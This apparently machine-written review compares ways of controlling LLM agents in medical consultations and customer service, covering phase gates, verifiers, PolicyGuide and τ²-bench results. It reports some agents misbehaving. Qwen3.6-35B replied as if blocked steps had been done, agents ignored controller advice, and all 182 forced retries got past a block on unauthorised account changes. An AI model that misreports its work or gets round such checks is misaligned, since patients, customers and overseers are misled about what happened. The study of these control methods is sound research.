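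The confidence that models state directly has become more accurate, at least on exam questions. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 medical multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 answered 82% to 84% correctly and was slightly underconfident, while GPT-4o was overconfident. Confidence is harder to estimate in consultations, because the facts arrive gradually. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 ways of estimating confidence during consultations and concluded that a credible estimate must account for how complete the information is.

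These tests mostly measure confidence in the leading answer, but the decision about the caller depends on a small probability further down the list. If a system gives each of 100 callers a 3% chance of a heart attack, about three should turn out to have one. Telling a true rate of 3% from 6% takes several hundred callers, so a developer can't check the estimate with a few dozen test conversations.

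### Whether calculated beliefs improve the questions

Saley and colleagues separated the effect of better questions from that of better reasoning after the interview, which the AMIE ablation couldn't do. They first let small models use the Bayesian network only to choose questions, then also for the final diagnosis. They scored each design by mean reciprocal rank, in which a case scores 1 if the correct diagnosis is ranked first, 0.5 if second, and so on.

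On a set of synthetic patients, better questions raised Qwen3 4B's score from 0.45 to 0.51, and using the network for the diagnosis raised it to 0.55. Qwen3 8B gained little from better questions (0.47 to 0.48) and much more from using the network for the diagnosis (0.48 to 0.56). The network therefore improves the questions that small models ask, but in three of the four comparisons it helped more with interpreting the answers.

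Larger models gained almost nothing. The table shows results for the full system.

| Model | Synthetic patients: alone → with network | Hospital lung cases: alone → with network |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 4B | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.45 → 0.55 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| Qwen 122B | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
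| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.78 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.74 |

The network scored only 0.53 by itself on the synthetic patients, so it could add little to a model that already scored 0.78. Gemini 3.8 Flash had also estimated the network's probabilities, so the network in effect gave it a simplified version of information it already had. A better network might help more. Qwen3 4B reached 0.70 with a network built from a million patient records, but this was still below Gemini's score without any network.

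Saley and colleagues also tried always asking the question with the highest information gain. This left Qwen3 4B at 0.46, barely better than with no network, and reduced Qwen3 32B from 0.61 to 0.51. They attribute the poor results to looking only one step ahead. The network's overconfidence may also have contributed, since a network that gives one answer too high a probability will underestimate how much a question could reveal.

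Information gain did better in *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026), where the model proposes several questions and the system then selects the most informative one. Some questions aim to refute the leading diagnosis, others to support one lower on the list, and one explores something new. The measure treats related diseases as partly the same, so distinguishing between two types of pneumonia counts for less than distinguishing pneumonia from a heart attack.

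Across 469 simulated cases, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the correct diagnosis first 5.7 percentage points more often when it did not choose its own questions than when it did. The advertised 27-point gain is relative to a model that asked no questions. With GPT-5.1, accuracy on one dataset rose from 48.1% to 50.4%, a difference of three patients out of 129.

The baseline that chose its own questions was also weak. On cases with the imaging results removed, it did only about one point better than the model that asked nothing, while MedClarify did almost 24 points better. Perhaps the baseline rarely asked for the scans, and telling it to ask might have closed much of the gap. MedClarify's stated confidence was also more accurate, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 37 to 16 percentage points. But MedClarify used a Bayesian update to combine old and new evidence, so this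 improvement can't be credited to the questions alone.

### Microsoft's simulated panel and the problem of anchoring

An early list of diagnoses can do harm if the system asks only about the diagnoses already on it, a problem called anchoring. One of Wong and colleagues' examples is a 50-year-old man with an hour of severe lower chest pain, caused by an inflamed pancreas. Without MedClarify, the model asked ten questions, mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed a heart problem. With MedClarify, it also asked about vomiting and alcohol and found the right cause. The wrong diagnosis would still have sent him to hospital, so under a rule that weighs errors by their consequences, this error matters less than its score suggests.

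*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult published cases into interactive ones. The system starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. In Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis tracks the three most likely diagnoses and their probabilities, Dr. Challenger counters anchoring by looking for evidence against the favourite, and Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests of little value. The instructions call for Bayesian updating, but the model writes the probabilities itself.

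The table compares OpenAI's o3 model alone and as a panel.

| Configuration | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a basic prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The standard panel solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, which was not a statistically significant difference, but it cost 40% less. MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across all the models tested, with the largest gains for weaker models. The gain from the standard panel was significant for every model except the two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini.

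The savings are hard to interpret because the baseline prompt included instructions to order enough tests and ask enough questions to reach a diagnosis, but nothing about cost. Adding an instruction for o3 to avoid unnecessary tests might have saved much of the money without a panel. The combined panels also had several attempts at each case, so some of their extra accuracy may come from repetition.

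Nori and colleagues read cases where the two designs disagreed and found that o3 alone often seemed to anchor on its first impression. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and solved the case for $795. This supports asking a cheap question before ordering an expensive test, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tracking probabilities, because the panel also had other roles.

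The panel commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold, and a rule like that would have stopped too early for the caller with chest pain. The benchmark's costs include visits and tests but not harm to patients, so missing a fatal disease counts the same as missing a mild one. Every patient in the benchmark has a serious or unusual illness, so the results can't show how often the panel would raise a false alarm in healthy people.

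### When the true cause is not on the list

Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the causes on the list. If the caller has a torn aorta and the list contains only heart attack, reflux and strain, the probabilities of those three will still add up to 100%, and more evidence may bring one of them close to 100% even though all three are wrong. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis*, a news report on a test of 21 models with 29 written cases, gives some reason to doubt that a model's list will be complete.

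Saley and colleagues found that, for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the synthetic patients, the network raised the score by 0.05 when its final list included the correct diagnosis and lowered it by 0.23 when it didn't, which happened in 22% of cases. Some of those interviews may have gone badly for other reasons. Still, Qwen3 4B gained 0.21 when the list was right and lost 0.17 when it was wrong, so as models improve, a correct list seems to help them less while a wrong one remains just as harmful.

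Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested for the same danger by replacing the correct option in their exam questions with "insufficient information". Some models kept choosing a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. The new option was slightly unfair, since a question might contain plenty of information and lack only the right answer. A medical system should have an entry for "none of these", with its own probability and action, such as referral to a doctor.

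A program can also detect answers that no listed cause explains well. In the worked example, the system assigned "yes" a probability of 0.23 before receiving that answer. If the probability is very low for several answers in a row, the list is probably missing a cause. The Belief-State Engine raises a flag only when an observation is impossible under its model, which is too late for most medical cases because a disease rarely makes a symptom impossible.

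Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tested a system that adds missing hypotheses during the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out which of five objects activate a machine, and whether one of them is enough or several must be present together. After a certain number of activations, the rule silently changed. Three versions of the agent received the same description of the task, which didn't mention that this could happen:

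- The basic agent had only the description.
- The second agent also had a graph of four phases (testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer).
- The third agent had the graph and four monitors, in which a smaller model looked for signs that the current hypotheses were inadequate. A monitor could add a new phase and notify the agent, for example, that the rule appeared to have changed.

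The table shows the results for 50 episodes per agent with a difficult second rule. An episode is "eligible" if the agent activated the machine at least once after the change.

| | Basic agent | Phase graph | Graph and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in eligible episodes | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 31 of 33 (93.9%) | 41 of 43 (95.3%) |
| Correct in all episodes | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Stopped without another activation after the change | 14% | 28% | 6% |

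Alderete and colleagues treat the eligible episodes as the main result and credit the graph with 94% of the improvement. But they adopted that measure after seeing earlier results, and it excludes the cases that matter most for stopping. An episode in which the agent saw its old combination fail and submitted the old answer anyway would not be eligible, because the agent had not activated the machine again. Over all episodes, the graph alone gave no advantage. It led the agent to test more thoroughly and trigger the change more often, but the agent then often stopped too soon, a problem the monitors corrected.

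The designers wrote the hypotheses that the monitors could add, including the rule change that the experiment tested. The experiment therefore shows that a timely reminder of a known possibility can help, which is useful for a hospital with a list of diagnoses that doctors often miss, but it doesn't show that a system can discover a possibility its designers overlooked. The experiment also didn't include an agent whose prompt simply warned that the rule might change.

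The monitors didn't help when the right objects activated the machine only 70% of the time. They detected the randomness in 77% of those episodes, but accuracy was 76.7% for the basic agent and 73.3% with monitors. The agent could identify that a failure might be due to chance, but it had no method for combining evidence from repeated trials. None of the three agents had a Bayesian calculation, which is designed to do this.

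## Who controls the move from one phase to the next

A program can control the move from one phase to the next strictly or loosely. It may withhold a diagnosis until the record is complete, or it may only add a reminder to the prompt, which the model can ignore.

### Guard conditions and three questions about control

In a finite-state machine, an event triggers a transition only if a guard condition is true. In the chest-pain protocol, the event is a new message from the caller, and the guard on the move from history-taking to advice requires all four slots to contain an answer.

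The term "phase control" conflates three questions: who judges whether the guard condition is true, who stores the current phase, and whether the model must follow the decision.

| Kind of control | Judge of the condition | Store of the phase | What the decision binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | The model, while replying | Transcript only | Nothing |
| Separate decision call, as in AMIE | A model | Program | The instructions the model receives |
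| Time or turn limit | A clock or counter | Program | The instructions the model receives |
| Program-checked slots | Code | Program | The instructions the model receives |
| Advisory reminder | Code or a model | Program | Nothing |
| Binding gate | Code or a model | Program | Whether an action takes effect |
| Controller that replies itself | Code | Program | The reply |

*SmartState* (2023), a system that guides participants through research studies, first checks whether an answer is clear, relevant and not missing anything important. If it is, a separate finite-state machine advances to the next question. The machine can't lose track of the current question, but it will advance too soon if the check wrongly accepts an answer.

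A timer avoids that kind of error. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), participants talked with a model in three stages, and a timer kept them in each stage for at least four minutes. The server chose the system prompt for the current stage, so the model neither timed the stages nor stored which one was current. But neither a timer nor the turn limit in g-AMIE depends on what the person has said. Code that checks four slots does better in this respect, although it usually relies on a model's earlier judgement, such as whether "a bit clammy" counts as sweating.

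### Showing, telling and enforcing

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how much binding matters by keeping the rules and the model the same and changing only the strength of control. In simulated office projects, the agent received a plan of ten steps, some of which had to wait for others. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again without asking for them to be redone. An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out every required step the right number of times and did nothing else.

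The first version of the agent had only the transcript, and the second also saw an accurate checklist at every turn. The third received a directive about the current request, such as "already done". The fourth received the directive and had a gate that refused forbidden steps.

| Successful episodes | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
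| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directive | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Directive and binding gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist often failed because the agent did not follow it. In one episode, Qwen3-235B wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then repeated it. The agent did better with an unverified ledger it wrote itself (70% success) than with the accurate checklist, so accuracy and external storage were not enough by themselves.

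Directives work only if the model follows them. In a harder version with 15 steps, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of the directives that told it not to act, Qwen3-235B followed 95%, and the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them. When Qwen3-235B could reason before each reply, the gate no longer had a statistically significant advantage over directives. Even without reasoning, the gate's advantage for that model depended on counting a step as done when the agent only quoted the step's code in a refusal.

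A gate works even when the model doesn't follow instructions, but it has to block the right steps. When another model reworded the user's requests, the component that matched requests to steps went from no errors to about one per episode. Success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with directives alone, while the versions without either hardly changed. A gate also can't make an agent take a step. Of the 68 steps that Qwen3-235B wrongly left out despite having the gate, the gate had blocked 35 by mistake.

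Enforcement lowered performance when the condition was a matter of judgement. PM-Bench tests whether an agent can recognise from a text that a planned task has become due. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the transcript alone and 0.55 with a gate that enforced another model call's judgement. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of them were correct. This result is a reason to be cautious about a binding gate on "the history is sufficient", which is also a judgement about free text.

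A gate should also notify the model in the same turn when it refuses a step. In 70 of 86 cases where the gate refused a step, Qwen3.6-35B's reply read as if the work had been done. This never happened with same-turn notification. In a clinic, such a reply could leave a patient believing that a blocked referral had gone through.

### Why checking the final action comes too late

Many safeguards check only the action with the most obvious consequences, such as a payment. In the telecom part of the customer-service benchmark that Kang and colleagues used, an agent handling an unpaid bill must first confirm that the bill is overdue and check the amount. It then sends a payment request, tells the customer to look for it, and takes the payment only after the customer accepts. It must then verify that the bill is marked as paid before telling the customer it has been paid.

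Suppose a safeguard checks only the step that takes the payment. If the agent requests payment without confirming that the bill is overdue, the safeguard can refuse the payment, but the customer has already received an improper demand for money. If the agent takes the payment correctly and then says the bill is paid without checking that it is, the safeguard can't catch this because it has already run.

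Kang and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They treat a conversation as a sequence of events, and a workflow *G* as a set L(G) of complete sequences that follow the procedure. A partial sequence τ is valid if some continuation ρ would turn it into one of those complete sequences:

P_G = {τ | there is a ρ such that τρ ∈ L(G)}

A first deviation is a pair (τ, e) in which τ is valid but becomes invalid when the agent adds the event *e*. In the example, τ is the conversation up to the point where the agent has found the bill, and *e* is the premature payment request. D_G is the set of all first deviations that can arise. C_S(G) contains those that a checking schedule *S* covers, which means that the verifier runs after τ and before *e* takes effect. With an ideal verifier, the schedule keeps every conversation valid if and only if

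C_S(G) = D_G

The proof starts from the empty conversation, which is valid. If the verifier checks every first deviation in time, it rejects each one, so the conversation stays valid at every step. If the schedule misses a first deviation that can arise, the agent may commit it. No later step can repair the resulting sequence τe, because τe would be valid if any compliant conversation began with it. A safeguard on account changes is therefore enough only if every first deviation is an account change.

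The theorem assumes a verifier that is never wrong and whose decisions are always enforced. Real verifiers are usually language models, which can make mistakes. One that judged each event correctly 99% of the time, independently, would judge all 20 events in a conversation correctly only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). PolicyGuide also doesn't meet the coverage condition, because its verifier runs only after each user turn and after a blocked account change, so the agent can deviate in between. Kang and colleagues therefore present their experiments as measuring a reduction in risk. In an audit of 18 failures, the verifier had transferred the customer to a human too early in 10.

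Validity also doesn't require progress or timeliness. An agent that does nothing never deviates from the workflow, and a delay breaks no rule unless the workflow contains a deadline. The theorem guarantees only that the agent follows the procedure the designers wrote. If that procedure has no emergency branch, the agent can ask a breathless caller about sweating without deviating from it.

### A controller that replies in the model's place

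A program can write most of the replies itself, as well as block bad ones. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, call a model run this way a Bellman language model, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. They observed that an agent makes the same decisions repeatedly, even when its wording differs. In 1,721 telecom support conversations, there were only 69 distinct combinations of the facts that mattered for the next decision.

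Their controller uses simple rules, such as text patterns, to read each message into a state. In telecom, the state records the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that prevents a fix, and the next check to make. Past cases supply the probability of each outcome and the cost of each move, here measured in customer turns. The best policy then follows from Bellman's equation:

V(x) = minₐ [ c(x, a) + Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′) ]

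V(x) is the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from state *x*. c(x, a) is the cost of making move *a* in state *x*, and P(x′ | x, a) is the chance that the move leads to state *x′*. In each state, the policy picks the move with the lowest total expected cost. If something important is hidden, such as which faults a phone has, the state also includes a belief about it.

For telecom, Vatsa and Eiers used a simpler rule. The controller divides each fault's probability by the number of turns needed to check it, and asks first about the fault with the highest score. In their worked example, a customer can't send picture messages. There is a 75% chance that roaming is off while she is abroad, a 50% chance that airplane mode is the fault, and a 50% chance that a network setting is wrong. The first two take one turn each to check and the third takes two, so the scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25,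 and the controller asks about travel first. Over eight example customers, this order takes 21 turns, while the other five possible orders take between 22 and 30. The full system uses the same rule to order 14 checks within the stages of the benchmark's troubleshooting guide.

When the state determines exactly what to send, such as an account lookup, a standard question or an instruction to change a setting, the controller sends it without calling the model. The model handles everything else, including unfamiliar states and replies that no rule can parse, and the controller updates the state from the model's answer. If the model tries to transfer the customer to a human before all the checks are done, the controller blocks the transfer and lists the remaining checks. It does this at most three times per conversation, then allows the transfer.

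The table shows how Qwen3.8-27B did on 114 tasks with simulated customers.

| Version | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Policy in the prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Policy and exact wording of messages in the prompt | 99 | 19.4 |
| Policy in the prompt, with reasoning | 103 | 19.5 |
| Controller without a model | 90 | 0 |
| Controller and model | 102 | 4.9 |
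| Controller and model with reasoning | 112 | 0.76 |

A good prompt and reasoning together came close to the controller's accuracy but still needed a model call for nearly every reply. The order of the checks made little difference, since a random order solved 97 tasks and the guide's order solved 103. The controller helped mainly by making every check and not giving up early. Without it, Qwen often handed customers over while useful checks remained.

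Vatsa and Eiers built three versions of the controller, fixing the errors found in each test before testing the next version on new tasks. Qwen solved 33 of 114 tasks alone and 109 with the final version. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 110 alone and 112 with the controller, which cut its cost per conversation from $0.49 to about $0.01. On 60 tasks with kinds of fault missing from the training data, Qwen solved 40.0% in all three attempts alone and 93.3% with the controller.

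The results were weaker outside telecom, except in inventory ordering, where the controller scored 0.625 and the best published method scored 0.538. In sorting failed software tests, the controller cost $14.16 per failure and a simple rule cost $13.23, a difference that could be due to chance. In software repair, where most of the work is writing code, the controller succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts, the same number as a rule that stopped the agent at its first passing test.

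An earlier software-repair controller only suggested when the agent should stop working, and the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions. That rate doesn't hold for advice in general, since the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment followed most directives. When the controller stopped the agent itself, token use fell by 36.5%, and the success rate was 40.0%, compared with 43.3% for the agent alone. But the agent can't ignore a binding decision when the controller is wrong, and more than half of the reduction in token use came from 12 runs abandoned at the first step.

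The method requires a list of possible moves and observable outcomes. A telecom customer can say within a minute whether picture messages work, but a clinic may learn about a missed heart attack days later or never. Bypassing the model is also dangerous. If a user writes "no sweating, but I can't breathe", a rule might match only the first half and trigger the next routine question, without any model processing the message on that turn.

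### An emergency during routine intake

In a simple flow chart, the program can leave history-taking only after it has four answers, so it keeps asking the breathless caller about sweating. A designer can add an emergency exit to every phase, but anyone who later adds a phase has to remember to give it one too.

Hierarchical statecharts, which the computer scientist David Harel introduced in the 1980s, solve this by placing phases inside a larger one. History-taking, advice and closing could all belong to a phase called "routine consultation", which has a single transition to "emergency". This interrupt is available in every inner phase, including any that designers add later. The chart can also store which inner phase was active, so after a false alarm the program returns to the question about sweating.

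One message can trigger two transitions. If the caller replies "I'm not sweating, but I can't breathe", her answer fills the last slot, which opens the advice phase, and also triggers the emergency transition. Harel's Statemate software gives priority to the outer transition, which here is the emergency. UML, a widely used standard for software diagrams, gives priority to the inner one, so the caller would get routine advice. The designer therefore has to make sure that the emergency transition takes priority. *Emora STDM* (2020), a framework for building dialogue systems, allows this by evaluating a separate set of rules on every user turn before the state machine moves. A rule with a high enough priority replaces the normal transition.

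The system still has to recognise the emergency. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on simulated and clinician-written conversations between emergency nurses and patients. The models' urgency ratings depended almost entirely on the opening complaint. Yet when asked for warning signs in the rest of the conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 per simulated patient in the most urgent group. A separate model call on every turn that looks only for warning signs might therefore catch an emergency that the interviewing model underrates, although Srirag and colleagues did not test that design.

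Such a call would also raise false alarms, because the two models agreed on an average of 1.8 warning signs even for the least urgent simulated patients. A statement like "I can't breathe" should lead straight to emergency advice, but a vaguer sign could lead to a short screening phase first. That phase could follow the consultation rules in *TeleMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for online medical consultations. They put emergencies before ordinary history-taking and allow the system to ask about up to four warning signs in one message, with "none of these" as a possible answer and no other questions. Under these rules, a referral or appointment doesn't mean the patient has received emergency care. The guard on leaving the emergency phase should therefore require more than the system's advice to call an ambulance.

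### Moving too early, getting stuck and changing the subject

Srirag and colleagues also let the models choose when to commit to an urgency level. Most models committed a quarter or halfway through the conversation after the opening complaint, while three expert clinicians tended to wait longer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct level and 0 is chance, the best model scored 0.295 and every clinician scored at least 0.887.

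Forcing the models to wait would not have been enough, because when they had to give ratings at fixed points, their ratings were no more accurate after the whole conversation than after the opening exchange. Turning on reasoning didn't help the stronger models. A program that keeps a model in the history-taking phase can't make it use what the patient says there. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, scoring 0.701, when it received a complete structured record instead of a conversation. This gives some support to supplying a compact record when the model has to decide, but nurses had compiled these records, which may have contained more information than the conversations did.

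The opposite problem is a phase that never ends. If the caller doesn't know whether her pain spreads, a guard that accepts only "yes" or "no" will keep her in history-taking. The slot needs an "unknown" value, and the phase needs a limit on repeated questions. When a policy is computed by optimization, a penalty on every move prevents endless loops, because never finishing would add up to an infinite penalty. If a chest-pain service reaches the limit on questions with a slot still empty, it should send the caller to a human or to emergency care, because moving on to ordinary advice would defeat the purpose of the guard.

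People also change the subject. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) simulated follow-up phone calls after cataract surgery. In one test, the patient interrupted an answer about sensitivity to light before the agent had explained when to seek help, and asked about something else. All four models failed to deliver the complete advice in all 30 calls. Without interruptions, three never failed and the fourth failed four times. The models were small or fast, with reasoning turned off, because a voice agent has to reply quickly.

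A prompt telling the agent to resume after an interruption barely helped. Three models still failed in every call and the fourth failed in 90%, though each model was tested on only ten calls. The models also failed to ask the full question in 37% to 83% of calls when a patient said "no" before the agent had finished asking about redness in the eye. Abrupt changes of subject made up only 3 of the 27 interruptions that Ellis and colleagues found in 35 real calls. In most of the others, patients started to reply after the first part of a longer answer, which also led all four models to drop advice in simulation.

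Ellis and colleagues propose a record of everything a call must cover, in which an item stays open until the agent has finished delivering it. They haven't tested this, but a program has one clear advantage over a prompt in handling interruptions. After an interruption, the transcript contained only the words the patient had heard, so the model had no record of the missing advice. The program that cut off the speech had the full text and could have saved the undelivered part.

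## Results in customer service and robot operation

Prompting and outside control are easier to compare in customer service than in medicine. Companies write their policies down, and code can check many of the conditions in them. In the support workflows of *Beyond IVR* (2026), for instance, the next step depends on whether the result of a lookup satisfies an expression such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'`. After a test conversation, a program can check whether the system made the right change to the customer's account. Researchers can also repeat a task many times to see how consistent a system is.

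However, the stakes are lower in customer service, because a company can usually reverse a mistaken refund but nobody can undo a missed heart attack. Benchmarks also count a mistaken refund and an unnecessary transfer to a human equally, as one failure each. Customer service experiments are therefore good evidence of whether a system follows a known procedure, but poor evidence of how often it would cause serious harm.

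### τ²-bench and Pass^k

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that most of these experiments use. It simulates an airline, an online shop and a telephone company. The agent's system prompt contains the company's policy, and the agent has tools for reading and changing accounts. Another language model plays the customer.

In the telecom tasks, the customer also controls a simulated phone. If airplane mode is blocking the connection, the agent has to ask the customer to turn it off, wait, and check the result. Each task combines two to nine faults, and at the end a program checks the outcome, such as whether the phone has service. Guiding the customer is a large part of the difficulty. GPT-4.1's success rate was about 18 points higher when the agent could operate the phone itself, and o4-mini's was about 25 points higher.

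An average success rate doesn't reveal whether a system is consistent, so the benchmark also reports Pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If a system succeeds in c of n recorded runs, its score on that task is

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes, and the benchmark averages it over all tasks. With three successes in four runs, a task scores 0.75 for Pass^1, 3/6 = 0.5 for Pass^2, 1/4 = 0.25 for Pass^3 and 0 for Pass^4.

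Pass^4 also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Without a guide, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 38.4% of telecom runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have passed about 2% of them four times in a row (0.384⁴ ≈ 0.02). It passed 19.3%, so it handled some tasks reliably and failed at others almost every time.

### How PolicyGuide steers the agent

PolicyGuide begins with a graph of the company's policy. GPT 5.4 wrote one graph per domain in advance, with 104 to 158 nodes, and Kang and colleagues checked the graphs against the policies without editing them. Each node specifies who must act, what they must do and what counts as completing it. An account change has its own permission node, which comes after the steps the policy requires first.

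Before the agent answers a customer, the verifier reads the policy, the graph, the conversation and the saved record of open requests. For each request, it moves forward from the saved node to the first unmet condition and gives the agent its next step. The customer's statement is enough to establish consent, but a tool result must confirm any fact that affects eligibility.

In one example, a customer asks for a flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent tries to book it immediately. The verifier makes the agent ask for the customer's ID, then load her profile. The agent must also search for flights, work out baggage and insurance, and get the customer to confirm a summary before it can book.

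The code stores each request's position in the graph, rejects any node outside it, and keeps a list of the account changes the agent may currently make. But the verifier is itself a GPT 5.4 call, so the stored position is only as accurate as the verifier's judgements.

The block on unauthorised changes works only once per customer message. When Kang and colleagues forced an agent to retry a change after the first refusal, all 182 retries went through. The block can therefore catch careless attempts, but it can't stop an agent that keeps trying. However, PolicyGuide gave in less often than an unguided agent when customers tried to talk it into forbidden changes.

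### Results in three domains

The table shows Pass^4 for a GPT 5.4 agent without a guide, with PolicyGuard (which checks only account changes) and with PolicyGuide.

| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0.460 | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.580 | 0.605 | 0.202 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.620 | 0.614 | 0.614 |

PolicyGuide's gain over no guide is large in telecom, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.53. In the airline tasks, the interval is 0.02 to 0.30. The retail gain is two tasks, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard in the airline tasks could also be due to chance.

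Kang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the differences between domains. They classified every rule in the policies and found that 54% of the telecom rules require one action to follow the outcome of another, compared with 5% for the airline and 4% for retail. Before cancelling a retail order, the agent needs the order's status, an accepted reason and the customer's confirmation, but it can collect these in any order, so one check just before the cancellation is enough. A telecom agent, however, has to diagnose a fault, have the customer fix it and test again before moving on.

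Retail may also have left little room for improvement because simulated customers make mistakes. In a review of 50 retail conversations, Barres and colleagues found six (12%) in which the simulated customer had made the task impossible. If such mistakes occurred independently at that rate, only about 60% of tasks would have four runs without one (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60), which is close to what all three systems scored. The mistakes probably cluster in particular tasks, which would raise this limit, but they still make it hard to tell good systems apart.

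In telecom, the separate scores for refusing forbidden changes and completing permitted ones are less reliable than the total scores. Two papers by Kang's team sort the same 114 tasks differently but report the same overall score for the unguided agent. In one paper, the agent reliably completed 14 of the 26 tasks classified as requiring a permitted change. In the other, it reliably completed 3 of 71.

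PolicyGuide's verifier cost roughly $0.40 per conversation, ranging from $0.34 in retail to $0.56 in telecom. It also made conversations take about five and a half times as long, with the average telecom conversation rising from 46 seconds to about four minutes. Single-run success in telecom rose from 38.4% to 86.6%, so each additional solved case cost just over $1. The retail gain, from 80.0% to 80.9%, may not be real, and if it is, each additional solved case cost nearly $40.

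### Removing the graph or the verifier

The two simpler versions of PolicyGuide help to show where the gains come from. One has no verifier, and the other has a verifier that keeps notes on open requests but has no graph. The table shows Pass^4, with smaller sets of 40 tasks for retail and telecom.

| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (40) | Telecom (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
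| Graph in the agent's prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Verifier with plain policy text | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| Verifier with graph and stored position | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

In telecom, the unguided agent completed 10 tasks. It completed 13 with the graph in its prompt, 14 with the verifier and plain policy text, and 27 with the full system, so the graph and verifier are much more useful together than separately. With only the graph, the agent has to repeatedly work out where it is in the graph while talking to the customer, and with only the policy text, the verifier has to work out the next step from several pages of prose.

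In retail, the agent passed 23 tasks every time without the graph in its prompt, but only 14 with it. Kang and colleagues don't establish why. In an earlier telecom test, Barres and colleagues rewrote the policy as a step-by-step workflow. This slightly helped two models in ordinary conversations, but lowered their scores when they were given the list of actions that would solve the task. Barres and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions confused the models. Retail has few rules about the order of steps, so a graph of 104 nodes may have been mostly a distraction.

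A prompt can still convey a telecom procedure well. Vatsa and Eiers more than tripled Qwen's success on the same kind of task with a prompt that contained their policy and the exact wording of messages. The poor result with PolicyGuide's graph may therefore come from how the graph presents the procedure or how much of it the agent has to read at once.

No version isolates the effect of storing the position in code. The agent with the graph in its prompt has the same information as the full system but uses much less computation. The verifier with plain text uses a similar amount of computation but lacks the graph. To measure what the stored position adds, Kang and colleagues would need to test a verifier that has the graph but must work out the current position again at every turn.

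The retail gain in this table also needs caution. PolicyGuide gained six tasks out of 40 here, but only two on the full set of 114, which includes those 40. Either it did worse than the unguided agent on the other 74 tasks, or the scores vary considerably between sets of runs.

### Right outcomes by the wrong route

An agent can restore a customer's service without following the required procedure, and Pass^4 would still count this as a success. Kang and colleagues therefore audited the order of steps in 160 telecom runs per system. Two of them separately derived the required steps from the policy and reconciled their lists. They checked, for example, whether the agent identified the customer, diagnosed the fault before trying to fix it, and tested the result.

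| | Right outcome | Right outcome and every step in order |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 79 of 160 | 28 of 160 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 |
| Verifier with plain policy text | 104 | 68 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

PolicyGuide raised the share of fully correct runs from 17.5% to 56.2%. Putting the graph in the agent's prompt was enough to achieve more than half of that improvement. It more than doubled the number of runs with every step in order, but left the number of right outcomes almost unchanged. For a service that mainly needs to follow its procedure, the long prompt therefore compares much better with PolicyGuide than it does on Pass^4.

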